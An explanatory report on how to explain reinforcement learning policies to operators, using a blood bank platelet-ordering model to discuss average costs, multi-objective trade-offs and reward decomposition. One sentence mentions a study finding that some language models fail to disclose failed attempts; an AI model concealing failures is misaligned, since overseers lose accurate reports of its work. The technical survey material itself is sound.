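# Explaining a reinforcement learning policy to the people who operate it

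## The policy, its operator and the blood bank example

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a sequence of decisions by trial and error. At each step the program, called the agent, observes its situation (the state), picks an action and receives a reward or a penalty. The state then changes, partly because of the action and partly by chance. Over many thousands of rounds, the agent adjusts its choices to maximize its total reward. Training produces a policy, a rule that assigns an action to every state the agent may observe. In much current work the policy is a neural network, and a reader could learn almost nothing from its weights about why it picks one action over another.

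The field of explainable reinforcement learning addresses this difficulty, and *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) reviews more than 250 papers. This report covers only what to tell the operator, the person responsible for the system that the policy controls or advises on. The operator is usually not the engineer who trained the policy.

### Ordering platelets

Platelets help blood to clot, and patients with cancer or severe bleeding need transfusions of them. They come only from voluntary donors and keep for about five days. A blood bank that orders too few puts patients at risk, but any it doesn't use in time are thrown away. *Blood platelet production with breaks* (Haijema and three colleagues, 2009) puts the usual loss in the United States and Western Europe at 15 to 20% of all platelets. *Simulation and OR (Operations Research) in Combination for Practical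 Optimization* (van Dijk, van der Sluis and colleagues, 2005) estimates that roughly half of a week's demand stays unpredictable even when the bank knows about planned surgery, which limits how much better planning can help.

Haijema and his colleagues modeled a regional blood bank in the Netherlands. In *COOL-MC*, Gross (2026) adapted their model, trained a neural network to do the ordering, and analyzed the network with the software tool of the same name.

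The model is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, and a transition function Tr(s, a, s′), which gives the probability of moving to state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the present state contains everything about the past that is relevant to the future.

For the blood bank, the state is the weekday and five counts, x1 to x5, where x1 is the number of units on their last day of shelf life and x5 is the number with five days left. Gross adds the pending order (units the bank has ordered but not yet received) and a marker for which half of the day the model is in. Each unit in the model represents four pools, and a pool is the amount one patient receives in a transfusion. Van Dijk and colleagues grouped the pools in fours because the exact calculation for a full-sized bank took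 on the order of 10^14 operations for one week. Even with the grouping, Gross's model has about 1.7 million states.

On a weekday the policy can order 0 to 30 units, as long as stock and order together stay within the store's capacity of 30. On weekends it can't order any. Demand follows a Poisson distribution, the standard one for counts of independent events, with a mean that depends on the weekday. Gross cuts demand off at 20 units.

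| | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean demand (units) | 6.5 | 5 | 8 | 5 | 6.5 | 1.75 | 3.25 |
| Mean demand (pools) | 26 | 20 | 32 | 20 | 26 | 7 | 13 |
| Ordering possible | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no |

An order arrives the next morning. Friday's order therefore arrives on Saturday, and the next delivery is on Tuesday, so the stock on the shelf on Saturday morning has to cover three days, with an average total demand of 11.5 units.

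### One day, step by step

On a Wednesday morning, for example, the shelf might hold 14 units: two in their last day, four with four days left and eight that have just arrived. The classes in between are empty because nobody could order on the weekend. The policy observes this state and orders, say, four units, which count as pending and cannot serve Wednesday's patients.

Next the model draws the day's demand, say five units. The bank issues its oldest stock first, so the two expiring units go out, followed by three of those with four days left. Any remaining last-day units would now expire, but there are none. The rest of the stock ages by a day, the four ordered units arrive, and Thursday opens with one unit with three days left, eight with four days left and four with five days left.

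If demand had been one, a single unit would have expired. If demand had been 16, the shelf would have emptied with two units of demand unmet, and Thursday would have started with only the four new units against an average demand of five. The model adds the delivery in the same step as it settles the day's demand, so a day with a shortage does not necessarily end in a state the model labels "empty".

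Gross's encoding divides each day into two steps, one for the order and one for everything that follows it. Gross uses a horizon of 200 steps, or 100 days, for training runs and for most of the analysis.

The penalty is 5 for each unit of unmet demand and 1 for each unit that expires. The model charges the average over all the demands that could have occurred that day, and not the shortage or waste that actually did:

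cost(s) = 5 × E[shortage] + 1 × E[outdating]

On the Wednesday above, the demand distribution gives an expected shortage of about 0.031 units and an expected outdating of about 0.003, so the penalty is roughly 0.16 however many patients turn up. The order of four units does not affect this penalty, so minimizing only the current day's penalty would give no reason to order anything. The order's effects begin on Thursday and may last until the end of the following Monday, when any of the four units still on the shelf will expire.

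A full store is not penalized in itself. Gross's text in places describes the second penalty as one on full inventories, but in the formula it applies only to units that expire.

Gross's model also omits a distinction between patients. In the original problem, which Haijema, Hendrix and colleagues describe in *Simulation to Discover Structure in Optimal Dynamic Control Policies* (2012), some patients should preferably get young platelets, and the bank serves them from the freshest stock while everyone else gets the oldest. Gross issues everything oldest first. A policy could therefore do well in Gross's version while giving old platelets to patients who ought to have fresh ones, because the penalty has no term for this. Gross also assumes that the policy observes the whole state. Farrington and colleagues drop that assumption in *Many happy returns* (2024), which models a hospital blood bank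 where some units issued the day before have not reached a patient and the policy cannot observe how many when it places the order.

### From policy to Markov chain

Gross's policy is deterministic and has no memory, so the same stock on the same weekday always leads to the same order, whatever happened the week before. A policy can also take the form of an order-up-to rule, which tops up the stock to a fixed level for each weekday. *Blood platelet production with breaks* reports that such rules are close to optimal.

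The exact optimal policy for a model of this kind is a table with one entry per state. Haijema, Hendrix and colleagues printed a few entries from such a table, all for a Wednesday with 14 products in stock, and the best order varies from three to seven depending on how old the 14 are. The best order is four when two products are in their last day, four have four days left and eight have five. It is seven when five are in their last day, one has four days left and eight have five. So a table, like a neural network, can be hard to read. An operator who had all of it on paper would still struggle to say what the policy does in general.

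During training, a policy is evaluated by its expected cost, which is the average total penalty it collects, with all objectives weighted into one number. If a model uses rewards instead of penalties, the same quantity is called the expected return. The expected cost is E[Σ γ^t · cost(s_t)], summed over the steps t, where the discount factor γ makes later penalties count for less. Gross sets γ at 0.99 per step, so a penalty loses about 2% of its weight with each day of delay. The network has three hidden layers of 256 neurons each. Gross trained it for 25,000 runs with proximal policy optimization, a common algorithm that improves a policy in small steps.

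Before anyone fixes a policy, the MDP leaves two matters open: what the bank will order and what the patients will need. Once the policy is fixed, only the second is left. The model has then become a Markov chain, a system that moves from state to state by chance alone, and because it comes from applying a policy to an MDP it is called the induced Markov chain. Its transition rule is

Tr(s, s′) = Tr(s, policy(s), s′)

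Applying the rule means looking up the action that the policy picks in state s, then reading off the MDP's probability of moving from s to s′ under that action. On the example Wednesday, with the order fixed at four, the 21 possible demands lead to only 13 different Thursday states, because any demand of two or less leaves the same stock and any demand of 14 or more clears the shelf. The probability of a cleared shelf is about 3.4%. Repeating this for every state that the policy can reach from the starting state gives the whole chain.

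According to Gross, the induced chain "fully characterizes the observable behavior of the policy". This is true within the model, but only for observable behavior. Two networks that place the same order in every reachable state induce the same chain, even if one computes its orders from the age of the stock and the other from something that is only correlated with age. The chain shows what the policy does in the model, but it does not show why the policy does it, or how well a model built on one Dutch bank's demand of about 144 pools a week fits another bank.

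### What operators have to decide

The operator in this example is a blood bank manager. In a chemical plant, the operator would be a process engineer, and in a power or telecommunications network, a network operator. Gross used the same tool on policies for intensive care patients in *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026), where the operator would be a physician. Another paper, *COOL-MC* (2026), applies it to the maintenance of a network of bridges.

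These people have to decide whether to deploy the policy, but none of them needs to know how the network computes its output. Gross suggests that a manager could first check the policy against stated safety requirements, for instance that the probability of running out stays below some limit.

Once the policy is running, the operator has to decide when to override it. The manager will sometimes know things that are not in the state, such as a serious accident nearby or a holiday on Thursday. *Designing a Resilient–Sustainable Supply Chain Network of Age-Differentiated Blood Platelets* notes that hospitals can place emergency orders outside the daily routine, although Gross's model does not include them. *Patient Blood Management for Platelet Transfusion*, a review that covers doctors' requests for individual patients, not stock, recommends software that discourages excessive requests but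 keeps an immediate override for major bleeding. An override is useful only if the operator can tell a bad recommendation from one that merely looks odd, such as an order for seven units when similar stock led to an order for three the day before.

The operator also cannot tell from the expected cost what to change. If the bank wastes too much blood, the remedy might be a different penalty ratio, a larger store, better demand figures or a newly trained policy.

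### One decision or the whole policy

These decisions call for explanations of different scope. A local explanation covers a single choice, such as why the policy ordered nine units this Friday morning, given the current stock. A global explanation describes the policy as a whole, for example whether it builds up stock before weekends. The manager considering an override needs a local explanation, and the manager deciding on deployment mostly needs a global one. Using one in place of the other is risky. Explanations of a dozen Friday orders do not show how the policy behaves after a run of heavy demand if none of those Fridays followed one, and a statement that is true of the policy in general may be false of this morning's order.

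The line between explaining a single action and explaining the whole policy is not perfectly sharp. Saulières notes that researchers have no agreed way to classify these methods, and places another target between the two, a particular sequence of interactions, such as the week leading up to a shortage. A readable policy also serves both purposes, since anyone who can read the entire rule can look up the line that produced today's order.

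Researchers disagree about what an operator should get in addition to the expected cost. Some would keep the objectives separate, so that a manager can see how much of the case for an order rests on avoiding shortage and how much on avoiding waste. Gross uses the induced chain to compute the probability of each outcome that matters to the bank, such as running out of stock within 100 days. Others measure which inputs, such as the age of the stock or the day of the week, most affect the decisions. Those who favor counterfactuals want operators to be able to ask what would have happened if the order, the stock or the policy had been different. Still others would replace the network with rules that a person can read, rather than try to explain it.

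## What an average cost tells an operator, and what it hides

*COOL-MC* reports an average reward of −47.13 for the network that Gross trained to order platelets. If that is the undiscounted total for a run of 100 days, the policy incurs about 0.47 penalty points a day, or 3.3 a week. One expired unit incurs one point, so a manager can read this as the equivalent of 3.3 expired units a week, in a region whose patients need about 36. The figure comes from the best stretch of training, so a fresh test could give a worse result.

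### The case for a single number

An average cost lets an operator rank any two policies. If one policy has an average cost of 3.3 points a week and another 3.5, the bank should use the first, provided the penalties reflect what the bank wants. Anyone who disagrees has to say which penalty is wrong and by how much, which is more useful than arguing about whether a policy looks cautious enough. With separate figures for waste and shortages, an operator can't rank a policy that has less waste but more shortages than another until someone decides how much waste a shortage is worth, and that means choosing a weight.

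The average is also easy to estimate. An analyst runs the policy in a simulator many times, adds up the penalties in each run and averages the totals. The error shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of runs. The method works equally well for a neural network, a printed table or a clerk's rule of thumb.

In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) offer an ambitious defense of using a single number. Their main hypothesis, that maximizing reward could account for all the abilities associated with intelligence, is much broader than the problem of running a blood bank. But they also make a narrower claim, that one stream of numbers can represent weighted combinations of objectives, trade-offs over time and an aversion to risk. They point to AlphaZero, which learned the board game Go from a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and developed openings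 and tactics that earlier researchers had tried to program as separate goals. They add that a solution to the general problem of maximizing reward also covers special cases such as multiple objectives, while a method built for a special case usually doesn't generalize.

In reply, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) argued in *Scalar reward is not enough* that multiple rewards are the more general case, since a single reward is a list of rewards with one entry. They accept that a game like Go may have one clear goal, but they think most decisions outside games involve several. They also consider who sets the weights on those goals, because the engineers who train a system often aren't the people who answer for its use, and those people need to see which trade-offs are available. A system with a single objective can give its users little more explanation than the state it perceived and the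 fact that its action maximized the reward.

The claim about cheapness also needs a qualification. It applies to a policy that is already trained, not to the training method, which may produce a good policy on one attempt and a poor one on the next. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) recounts work by Agarwal and colleagues on a benchmark of Atari games. With only five training runs per game, a change that did nothing looked like an improvement in about half of all comparisons. So an operator whose supplier retrains the policy every year can't assume that last year's figure still applies.

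### Two policies with the same cost

Let J1 be the average number of units short per week and J2 the average number that expire. The expected cost, ignoring discounting, combines them with weights w1 and w2:

J = w1 J1 + w2 J2

Many pairs of J1 and J2 give the same J. Gross's policy incurs 3.3 points a week, which could mean 0.66 units short and no waste, 3.3 units expired and no shortages, or a mix of the two.

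In an invented example, policy A leaves the bank short by 0.2 units a week and lets 1.0 expire, while policy B leaves it short by 0.04 and lets 1.8 expire. With Gross's penalties, both have a weekly cost of 2.0 (5 × 0.2 + 1.0 for A, 5 × 0.04 + 1.8 for B). Over a year, at four pools to a unit and one pool to a transfusion, policy A fails to supply about 42 transfusions from stock and throws away 208 pools, while policy B fails to supply about 8 and throws away 374.

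A defender of the single number has a good answer to this. A weight of 5 means that one unit short is exactly as bad as five expired, and B makes exactly that trade, with 0.16 fewer units short and 0.8 more expired. If the bank believes in its weights, it should be indifferent, and the tie is correct. But a manager who saw both pairs of figures might well have a strong preference, and that preference would be evidence that the weights are wrong. The total alone could never prompt it. The ranking is also sensitive to the weight:

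| Penalty per unit short | Cost of A | Cost of B | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.60 | 1.92 | A |
| 5 | 2.00 | 2.00 | tie |
| 10 | 3.00 | 2.20 | B |

In practice, designers often have no obvious way to set the weights. Lademann, Vincent and colleagues (2026), in *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems*, analyze a policy that runs the heating network of a research factory. Gas, electricity and maintenance have prices, but a supply that is too cool and extra engine starts do not. The designers therefore weighted the penalties for these two relative to the monetary costs, using the factory's existing rule-based controller as a reference.

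In 90 simulated days the learned policy clearly outperformed that controller, with a total reward of −1345 against −1839. Over the same period, the average run of the plant's gas engines fell from 15.6 hours to 4.4. That is still above the manufacturer's three-hour minimum, but frequent starts wear engines out. The reward includes a penalty for switching on, so the policy scored higher even with the extra starts counted against it. A maintenance manager might have set a different penalty, but would need the runtime figure to see that the engines were starting more often.

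### Trade-offs that no weights can reach

A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy does better on one objective without doing worse on another. The Pareto front is the set of all such policies. If A and B were the only two policies available, both would be on it. A third policy with 0.2 units short and 1.2 expired would not be on the front, because A wastes less with the same shortage.

Researchers in multi-objective reinforcement learning try to find the whole front, or a good part of it, and leave the choice of policy to the user. *TREX* (Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) describes the usual procedure, in which the user looks at the return for each objective and picks the policy whose balance suits them. In one of the paper's examples, a simulated robot runs faster with long leaps but uses less energy with short strides.

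Vamplew and colleagues point out that where the front is concave, a designer cannot reach every policy on it by trying different weights. Suppose the bank also has a policy C, with 0.12 units short and 1.5 expired. Neither A nor B beats C on both counts, so C belongs on the front. But A has a lower average cost than C when the penalty per unit short is below 6.25, and B has a lower average cost than C when the penalty is above 3.75. These ranges overlap, so at least one of the two beats C at every weight. A bank with a firm limit of 1.6 expired units a week would still want C, because B breaks the limit and A has more shortages.

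The gap is smaller than it looks because the bank could toss a coin at the start of the year to choose between A and B. Its expected figures would then be 0.12 units short and 1.4 expired, the same shortage as C with less waste. The objection therefore applies mainly to deterministic policies like Gross's, or to banks that want to meet the limit every year and not just on average over coin tosses.

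Vamplew and colleagues also mention lexicographic preferences, in which any reduction in shortage, however small, takes priority over any amount of waste. No single number can represent such preferences in general. But if there are finitely many policies, as with the deterministic, memoryless policies in Gross's model, a large enough penalty on shortage leads to the same choice of policy as the lexicographic preference.

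### The same average with a different worst week

J1 is itself an average, so even when an operator sees it separately, it can hide how often shortages happen and how large they are. In another invented example, one bank is short by one unit in one week out of five, and a second bank is short by ten units in one week out of fifty. Both average a shortage of 0.2 units a week, and with equal waste they have the same expected cost. But the first bank has to find four pools from elsewhere every month or so, which sounds manageable, while the second has to find 40 about once a year.

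A quantile or a tail average can distinguish them. A quantile is the cost that a given share of weeks stays at or below. A tail average, called conditional value at risk in finance, is the mean cost over the worst weeks, such as the worst 5%.

| Weekly shortage, in units | Frequent small shortfalls | Rare collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 95% quantile | 1 | 0 |
| 99% quantile | 1 | 10 |
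| Mean of the worst 5% of weeks | 1 | 4 |

The 95% quantile makes the second bank look safer because the bank collapses in only 2% of weeks, which lie beyond the cutoff. The tail average includes those weeks, although it dilutes them with ordinary ones. If an operator gets only one figure for the worst weeks, a tail average is probably more useful, together with the share of weeks it covers.

Silver and colleagues claim that a reward can express an aversion to risk. If each shortfall happens on a single day and the designer sets the penalty to the square of that day's shortage, the first bank averages 0.2 penalty points a week and the second averages 2, so the expected cost would strongly favor the first bank. But the designer has to build this aversion in before training. The penalty in Gross's model is proportional to the shortage, so being ten units short on one day adds the same penalty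 as being one unit short on each of ten days.

An operator also can't identify the worst weeks from Gross's penalties by looking at individual runs instead of their average. The model bases each penalty on the expected shortage, not the actual one, so a simulated day on which the shelf empties gets the same penalty as a quiet day that began with the same stock. Anyone who wants quantiles or tail averages has to record the actual shortages. This takes long simulations, since 100 examples of a week that happens once in fifty require about 5,000 simulated weeks, or 96 years. A computer can simulate that many weeks quickly, but a bank can't get them from its own records. An analyst with a complete model can also compute the probability of running out without sampling.

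### What the reward leaves out

The total doesn't directly reflect anything the designers leave out of the reward. Gross's model, for example, leaves out the age of the platelets a patient receives. Lademann and colleagues judge the heating plant by five measures, including energy efficiency and carbon dioxide emissions, but the reward terms they list include neither of these two. Both improved in simulation, presumably because burning less gas also saves money. On the real plant, the learned policy was less efficient than the old controller but had slightly lower emissions.

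Designers often leave desired behaviors out of the reward on purpose. In *BXRL*, Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026) give the example of a walking robot rewarded only for moving forward. It learns to balance because falling over is slow, so nobody has to define balance. This saves a lot of work, but the designers then have no figure for how well the robot balances. Rachum and colleagues propose that users define such figures themselves. They define a behavior measure as any function that takes a policy and returns a number, so expected return is just the measure that training maximizes. For the blood bank, a measure could be the average order on Fridays when stock is low.

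A music recommender could perform well overall but play the same song in response to 10% of requests. Each choice of the song may be fine on its own, so explaining any one of them would not reveal the fault, and neither would the average score.

A reward can also include the right events but give them the wrong values. *Q-Learning Lab* (2026), which describes a teaching tool, includes a small world with pits that the agent should avoid. When the instructors set the reward for falling into a pit to +20, the best possible policy was to head for the nearest pit and end the run there. The learning algorithm found that policy in all ten attempts, so its return was as high as the reward allowed. Comparing the return with the optimum can still help locate the fault. An agent that ends up in pits because it has learned badly will have a return below the optimum. When the return matches the optimum,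 as it does here, the fault must lie in the reward.

### Similar returns, different behavior

All of the blood bank policies above except Gross's are invented, but there is good evidence that real policies with similar returns can behave quite differently. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) note in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* that one objective can have several optimal policies, which typically visit different states or take different actions. They also produced networks that behave identically but rely on different inputs.

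In *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026) measured how much policies differ when only the randomness in training changes. They trained ten policies with each method on each of 18 simulated control tasks. Standard methods produced policies that achieved high returns but assigned very different probabilities to the same actions. On a running task where the policies performed well, one started with a small hop, another walked first, and a third made a medium hop before a larger jump.

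The team then changed the training so that the policy acts more randomly wherever its two internal estimates of an action's value disagree. This reduced the divergence about a hundredfold without lowering returns, except at the strictest settings, which lowered one method's return by roughly 5% and the other's by more than 10%. Much of the variety therefore arose by chance during training and was not needed for good performance.

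These differences can matter once a policy leaves the simulator. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 paper on robot manipulation, describes policies that learned to insert a peg into a hole. Some turned the peg around by dropping it above the hole and catching it again, which worked in simulation but tended to fail on a real robot, where the timing is less exact. The researchers trained several policies and kept the one that succeeded most often when they added random noise to its actions. Success under noise correlated well with performance on the real robot.

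Language models show the same pattern. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026) reports that models with similar task performance can differ in whether they disclose failed attempts. Tiny differences in how the computer carried out its arithmetic changed this behavior, even with the same data in the same order.

None of these studies concerns inventory, but work by Haijema and his colleagues suggests that the same is true of platelet stocks. An order-up-to rule ignores the age of the stock, yet its cost is close to that of the optimal table, which takes age into account.

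### Choosing a policy and describing one

The objections to a single average cost apply mostly when it is used to describe a policy. If the weights are the bank's own, the reward includes everything the bank cares about, and the penalties reflect how it feels about rare disasters, then the policy with the lower expected cost is the better choice, however strange its orders look. This holds even when policies with similar returns behave differently, since two quite different ordering plans can be equally good. A firm limit on waste is an exception, because minimizing a weighted sum can miss the policy that a bank with such a limit would want.

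In three days on the real heating plant, the learned policy scored −297 and the old controller −95, a reversal of the result in simulation. Lademann and colleagues caution that these totals are hard to compare because the real runs started from different conditions. But the old controller also kept the supply closer to its target temperature, falling 1.1 degrees short compared with 3.5 for the learned policy. On this evidence, an operator who saw only the totals would have been right to go back to the old controller.

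The same operator could not have told from the total what to fix. The learned policy never used one of the two engines and kept switching the heat store between charging and discharging, without taking advantage of changes in the price of electricity. Lademann and colleagues suspect that the policy lacked forecasts, that the weights gave too little support to long-term savings, and that the discount factor made future rewards count too little. Each possible cause calls for a different fix, but all of them would appear in the total only as a lower score.

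## Splitting the reward into separate objectives

An average cost combines every objective into one number, so the simplest remedy is to keep a separate estimate for each objective as well. The agent still picks the action with the best total, but the operator can read the estimates one by one. Researchers call this reward decomposition. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019) set out a version that later methods extend. They observe that many rewards are already sums. One reward for the video game Dota 2, for example, adds up more than ten terms, including kills, deaths and net worth, and ordinary training mixes them into a single number.

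### Why 14 units and not six

Many reinforcement learning programs learn a Q-value for each action. Q(s, a) is the total discounted reward to expect if the agent takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. When the reward is a sum of components, so is the Q-value:

Q(s, a) = Q_1(s, a) + Q_2(s, a) + … + Q_n(s, a)

To explain why the agent took action a and not action b, Juozapaitis and colleagues compare the two actions objective by objective:

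Δ_i = Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, b)

A positive difference is an advantage of a, and a negative one is a disadvantage.

Suppose the policy orders 14 units on a Friday morning when the manager would have ordered six. The reward in this example has three terms, which penalize shortage, outdating, and giving old platelets to patients who should get young ones. Gross's model lacks the third term. The values are invented, and they are negative because they are penalties.

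| Objective | Order 14 | Order 6 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortage | −12.0 | −17.0 | +5.0 |
| Outdating | −6.5 | −5.5 | −1.0 |
| Age of platelets | −4.1 | −3.5 | −0.6 |
| Total | −22.6 | −26.0 | +3.4 |

The larger order adds one point to the outdating penalty and 0.6 points to the age penalty, but it cuts the shortage penalty by five points, equivalent to roughly one unit of unmet demand.

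With ten objectives such a table gets long, so Juozapaitis and colleagues also define a minimal sufficient explanation, the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages. The program adds up the disadvantages of the chosen action, here 1.0 + 0.6 = 1.6. It then collects advantages, starting with the largest, until their sum exceeds 1.6, which in this case takes only the advantage on shortage.

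The explanation also includes the disadvantages that make all of those advantages necessary. To find them, the program drops the smallest advantage from the set and looks for the fewest disadvantages that outweigh the rest. Here the set has only one advantage, so nothing remains after the drop and one disadvantage is enough. The program picks the larger one, outdating. The manager learns that the policy ordered 14 to avoid shortages, even though this leads to some waste. The explanation leaves out the age of the platelets.

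On another Friday the shelf is fuller, but most of the stock is old. The larger order has an advantage of 0.9 on shortage and 0.3 on age, against a disadvantage of 1.0 on outdating. Shortage alone no longer outweighs outdating, so the explanation must include both advantages. It must also include outdating, because the 0.9 that would remain without age is less than 1.0. The explanation therefore contains all three objectives and is no shorter than the table.

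The minimal explanation leaves out the total difference, which a manager considering an override probably needs most. Ordering six would lose an expected 3.4 points on the first Friday but only 0.2 on the second, so a manager who expects a quiet weekend could safely order six on the second. With only three objectives, a bank may as well show the whole table.

### Learning the components together

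It is tempting to train each component separately, as if it were a small problem of its own. An earlier method, the hybrid reward architecture, did this. After each step, it moves the estimate for objective i toward

r_i + γ · max Q_i(s′, a′)

where r_i is the reward just received for that objective and the maximum is over the next actions a′. Each component therefore assumes that all later actions will serve its own objective. For the blood bank, the shortage component would assume that the bank orders generously every day from tomorrow, and the outdating component that it orders almost nothing. Both futures look good, but no bank can have both, so the sum is too optimistic.

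Juozapaitis and colleagues instead first find the next action a⁺ that maximizes the sum of the components, and then move every component toward

r_i + γ · Q_i(s′, a⁺)

All the components are now based on the same future actions, the ones the agent will take. The team proved that the components converge to the correct values for the optimal policy when those values are stored in a table and training keeps returning to every state and action. They have no such proof for neural networks.

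In a small grid world with cliffs, a monster, gold and treasure, where the true values could be computed, the jointly trained components ended up with almost no error, while the separately trained ones were far off. In one cell directly below the treasure, the separately trained agent kept walking into a wall until time ran out because of how its gold component valued the moves. Taking the treasure ends the game, but after bumping into the wall the agent could in principle still fetch the gold. The gold component therefore gave every move except the correct one value for gold that the agent never collected.

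In a simulated moon landing, the same fault led the separately trained agent to let the craft crash without firing its engines, because that avoided the penalties for fuel, speed and instability.

A correctly trained agent landed safely, but its reward components showed that its choices near the landing pad depended mostly on shaping rewards, which designers add to guide learning. Here, those rewards were for low speed and closeness to the pad. The penalty for crashing hardly affected its choices. This isn't necessarily a fault in an agent that lands well, but anyone who assumed it was braking to avoid a crash would have been wrong.

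### Adding the split to a finished policy

This method needs an agent that learns Q-values, and the agent's designers have to split the reward before training. Gross's network meets neither condition. Proximal policy optimization trains a network to pick orders directly, without learning a separate value for each possible order.

In *CrystalBox*, Patel, Abdu Jyothi and Narodytska (2024) avoid this by leaving the policy unchanged and training a second neural network to predict the reward components. They intended the method for operators of computer networks. One test policy picks the picture quality for each few seconds of a streamed video, and is rewarded for quality and penalized for changing quality and for stalling. Another sets the sending rate of an internet connection, and its reward combines throughput, delay and data loss.

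Patel and colleagues replay recorded network conditions and let the trained policy act on them. Some runs start with an exploratory action, so that the data also cover actions the policy would not choose. For each state and action, they compute the discounted sum of each reward component from that point on, and train the second network to predict these sums. This network takes the policy network's internal summary of the state as input, so it needs less data.

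On recordings held back from training, these predictions had a smaller error than two alternatives that estimate the components by sampling possible futures. This held for every component in both applications, for both chosen and unchosen actions. A prediction took under 10 milliseconds, compared with 50 to 250 for sampling. The predictions could still be inaccurate in absolute terms, and the test relies on recorded runs because nobody can compute the true values for the internet. The predictor was also good at warning of long stalls, all of which the sampling methods missed. Sampling caught more of the large drops in quality, but with more false alarms.

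The team also tried training the policy and the predictor at the same time. Giving the predictor more weight made the policy worse without improving the predictions, which is a practical reason to train the predictor after the policy.

In one case, the reward components suggested how to fix a video policy that kept lowering the quality even when conditions looked good. The predictor showed that the stalling penalty, which had a weight of 100, dominated these decisions. With weights of 25 and 10, the policy lowered the quality less often in such conditions, and stalling was less often the reason. A blood bank could probably use the same method on Gross's network, since it has a simulator to generate the runs.

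### When the penalties fall

Each component is still a sum over time. Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, split it further, into the outcome to expect at each future step. If O_h(s, a) is the expected outcome h steps after the agent takes action a, then

Q(s, a) = Σ γ^h · O_h(s, a)

The outcome can be a component of the reward or an event such as an empty shelf. For an event, O_h is the probability that it happens at step h. The program learns the O_h values by estimating totals over one step, two steps, three steps and so on, and subtracting each total from the next.

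The extra eight units in the Friday order reduce shortages on Saturday, Sunday and Monday, before the next delivery, and cannot expire until the end of Wednesday. A manager who knows that Tuesday and Wednesday will be busy could therefore give less weight to the predicted waste.

Ruggeri and colleagues tested the method on a simulated taxi that has to collect a passenger and deliver them without running out of fuel. Traffic blocks one move in ten, and blocked moves still use fuel. With ten units of fuel, the most likely plan was to pick up the passenger after four or five steps and finish after nine or ten. With nine units, the taxi was likely to refuel first, and the pickup moved to step 18 or later. An operator who saw only a single Q-value for each state could not tell that the policy had switched plans.

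The average squared error of the predicted probabilities was below 0.001 for every event. But the largest single error, averaged over ten training runs, was 0.78, for the probability that the taxi would move at a given step. This error occurred for actions the policy did not choose. Operators ask about such actions when they compare two orders, so a low average error gives them little assurance about a particular case.

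In *Explaining the Future Context of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents' Decision-Making*, Towers (2025) builds a similar split into the agent, which outputs an expected reward for each of the next N steps. A language model then summarizes these figures in words for users without technical training.

### Trade-offs across the whole policy

All of these methods explain one action at a time, but a manager deciding whether to deploy a policy wants to know what the whole policy gives up and what it gains in return. *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* (Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan, 2020) explains these tradeoffs by comparing the policy with alternatives on the Pareto front.

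For each objective, the program looks for another policy that improves that objective by some minimum amount and gives up as little as possible on the others. It then puts the gains and losses into a sentence template. In one example, the explanation is that a delivery robot could have arrived five minutes sooner, but with 0.4 more expected collisions, which the time saved does not justify. If no alternative improves an objective, the explanation is that its value is already the best possible. In a test with 99 participants, those who saw these comparisons had 3.8 times the odds of judging correctly whether a plan matched a given set of priorities.

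If the minimum improvement is too small, the program may return a near copy of the original policy, from which the user learns nothing about the trade-off.

The program searches under a limit instead of adjusting weights, so it can also find policies that no choice of weights would produce. In the earlier example, a bank that started from policy B could find policy C this way, and the manager could then decide whether 0.3 fewer expired units a week are worth 0.08 more units short.

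The method assumes that the original policy is optimal for its weights and that a solver can handle the complete model. A trained network may not be optimal, so an alternative might beat it on every objective, a case the template doesn't cover. The search also needs a yes-or-no variable for every combination of state and action, so a model with 1.7 million states would need millions of them. A blood bank might do better to train a dozen networks with different weights and compare them.

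Rajapakse and colleagues designed TREX to find the behaviors that produce a policy's trade-off between objectives. They record 25 runs of a trained policy, cut them into overlapping stretches of 20 steps, and group similar stretches into clusters. They train a smaller policy to imitate the original from all the recordings. Then they train more copies, leaving out a different cluster each time, and measure how the return for each objective changes.

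They tried this on three simulated robots. The clearest result came from a two-legged runner with equal weights on speed and saving energy:

| Training data | Speed return | Energy-saving return |
|---|---|---|
| All clusters | 1781 | 2129 |
| Without cluster 0 | 2387 (+34%) | 1813 (−15%) |
| Without cluster 1 | 2206 (+24%) | 2004 (−6%) |
| Without cluster 2 | 1273 (−29%) | 2360 (+11%) |

On video, cluster 0 consists of small, slow hops, so it makes sense that the robot runs faster and uses more energy without them. The paper's discussion at one point states the opposite effects, but its returns and videos agree with each other. Cluster 1 fits less well, because the robot also sped up without its strides, which Rajapakse and colleagues describe as longer and faster than those in cluster 0.

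One four-legged robot was rewarded for distance in two directions. Leaving out a cluster of diagonal movement reduced both returns by 13 to 14%, which suggests that this behavior served both objectives. In other settings, leaving out a cluster had almost no effect. For example, when the runner's weights favored speed three to one, leaving out any of six clusters changed neither return by more than 5%.

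These figures warrant caution because they describe the imitation, which sometimes differs from the original by as much as the effects the method is supposed to measure. For a swimming robot with most of the weight on saving energy, the imitation's speed return was 36% higher than the original's, while leaving out a cluster changed it by at most 28%. The paper also gives only one figure per policy and doesn't show how much the results vary over repeated training, so some of the smaller changes may be due to chance. Each additional cluster also requires training another policy.

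### Missing terms, hidden errors and averages

A split can only separate terms that someone wrote into the reward. *TalkToAgent* (2025) automates the split by giving a language model the reward's code and a short description of the system, and asking it for a list of named components. This still can't recover an objective that the code leaves out, such as the age of the platelets in Gross's model.

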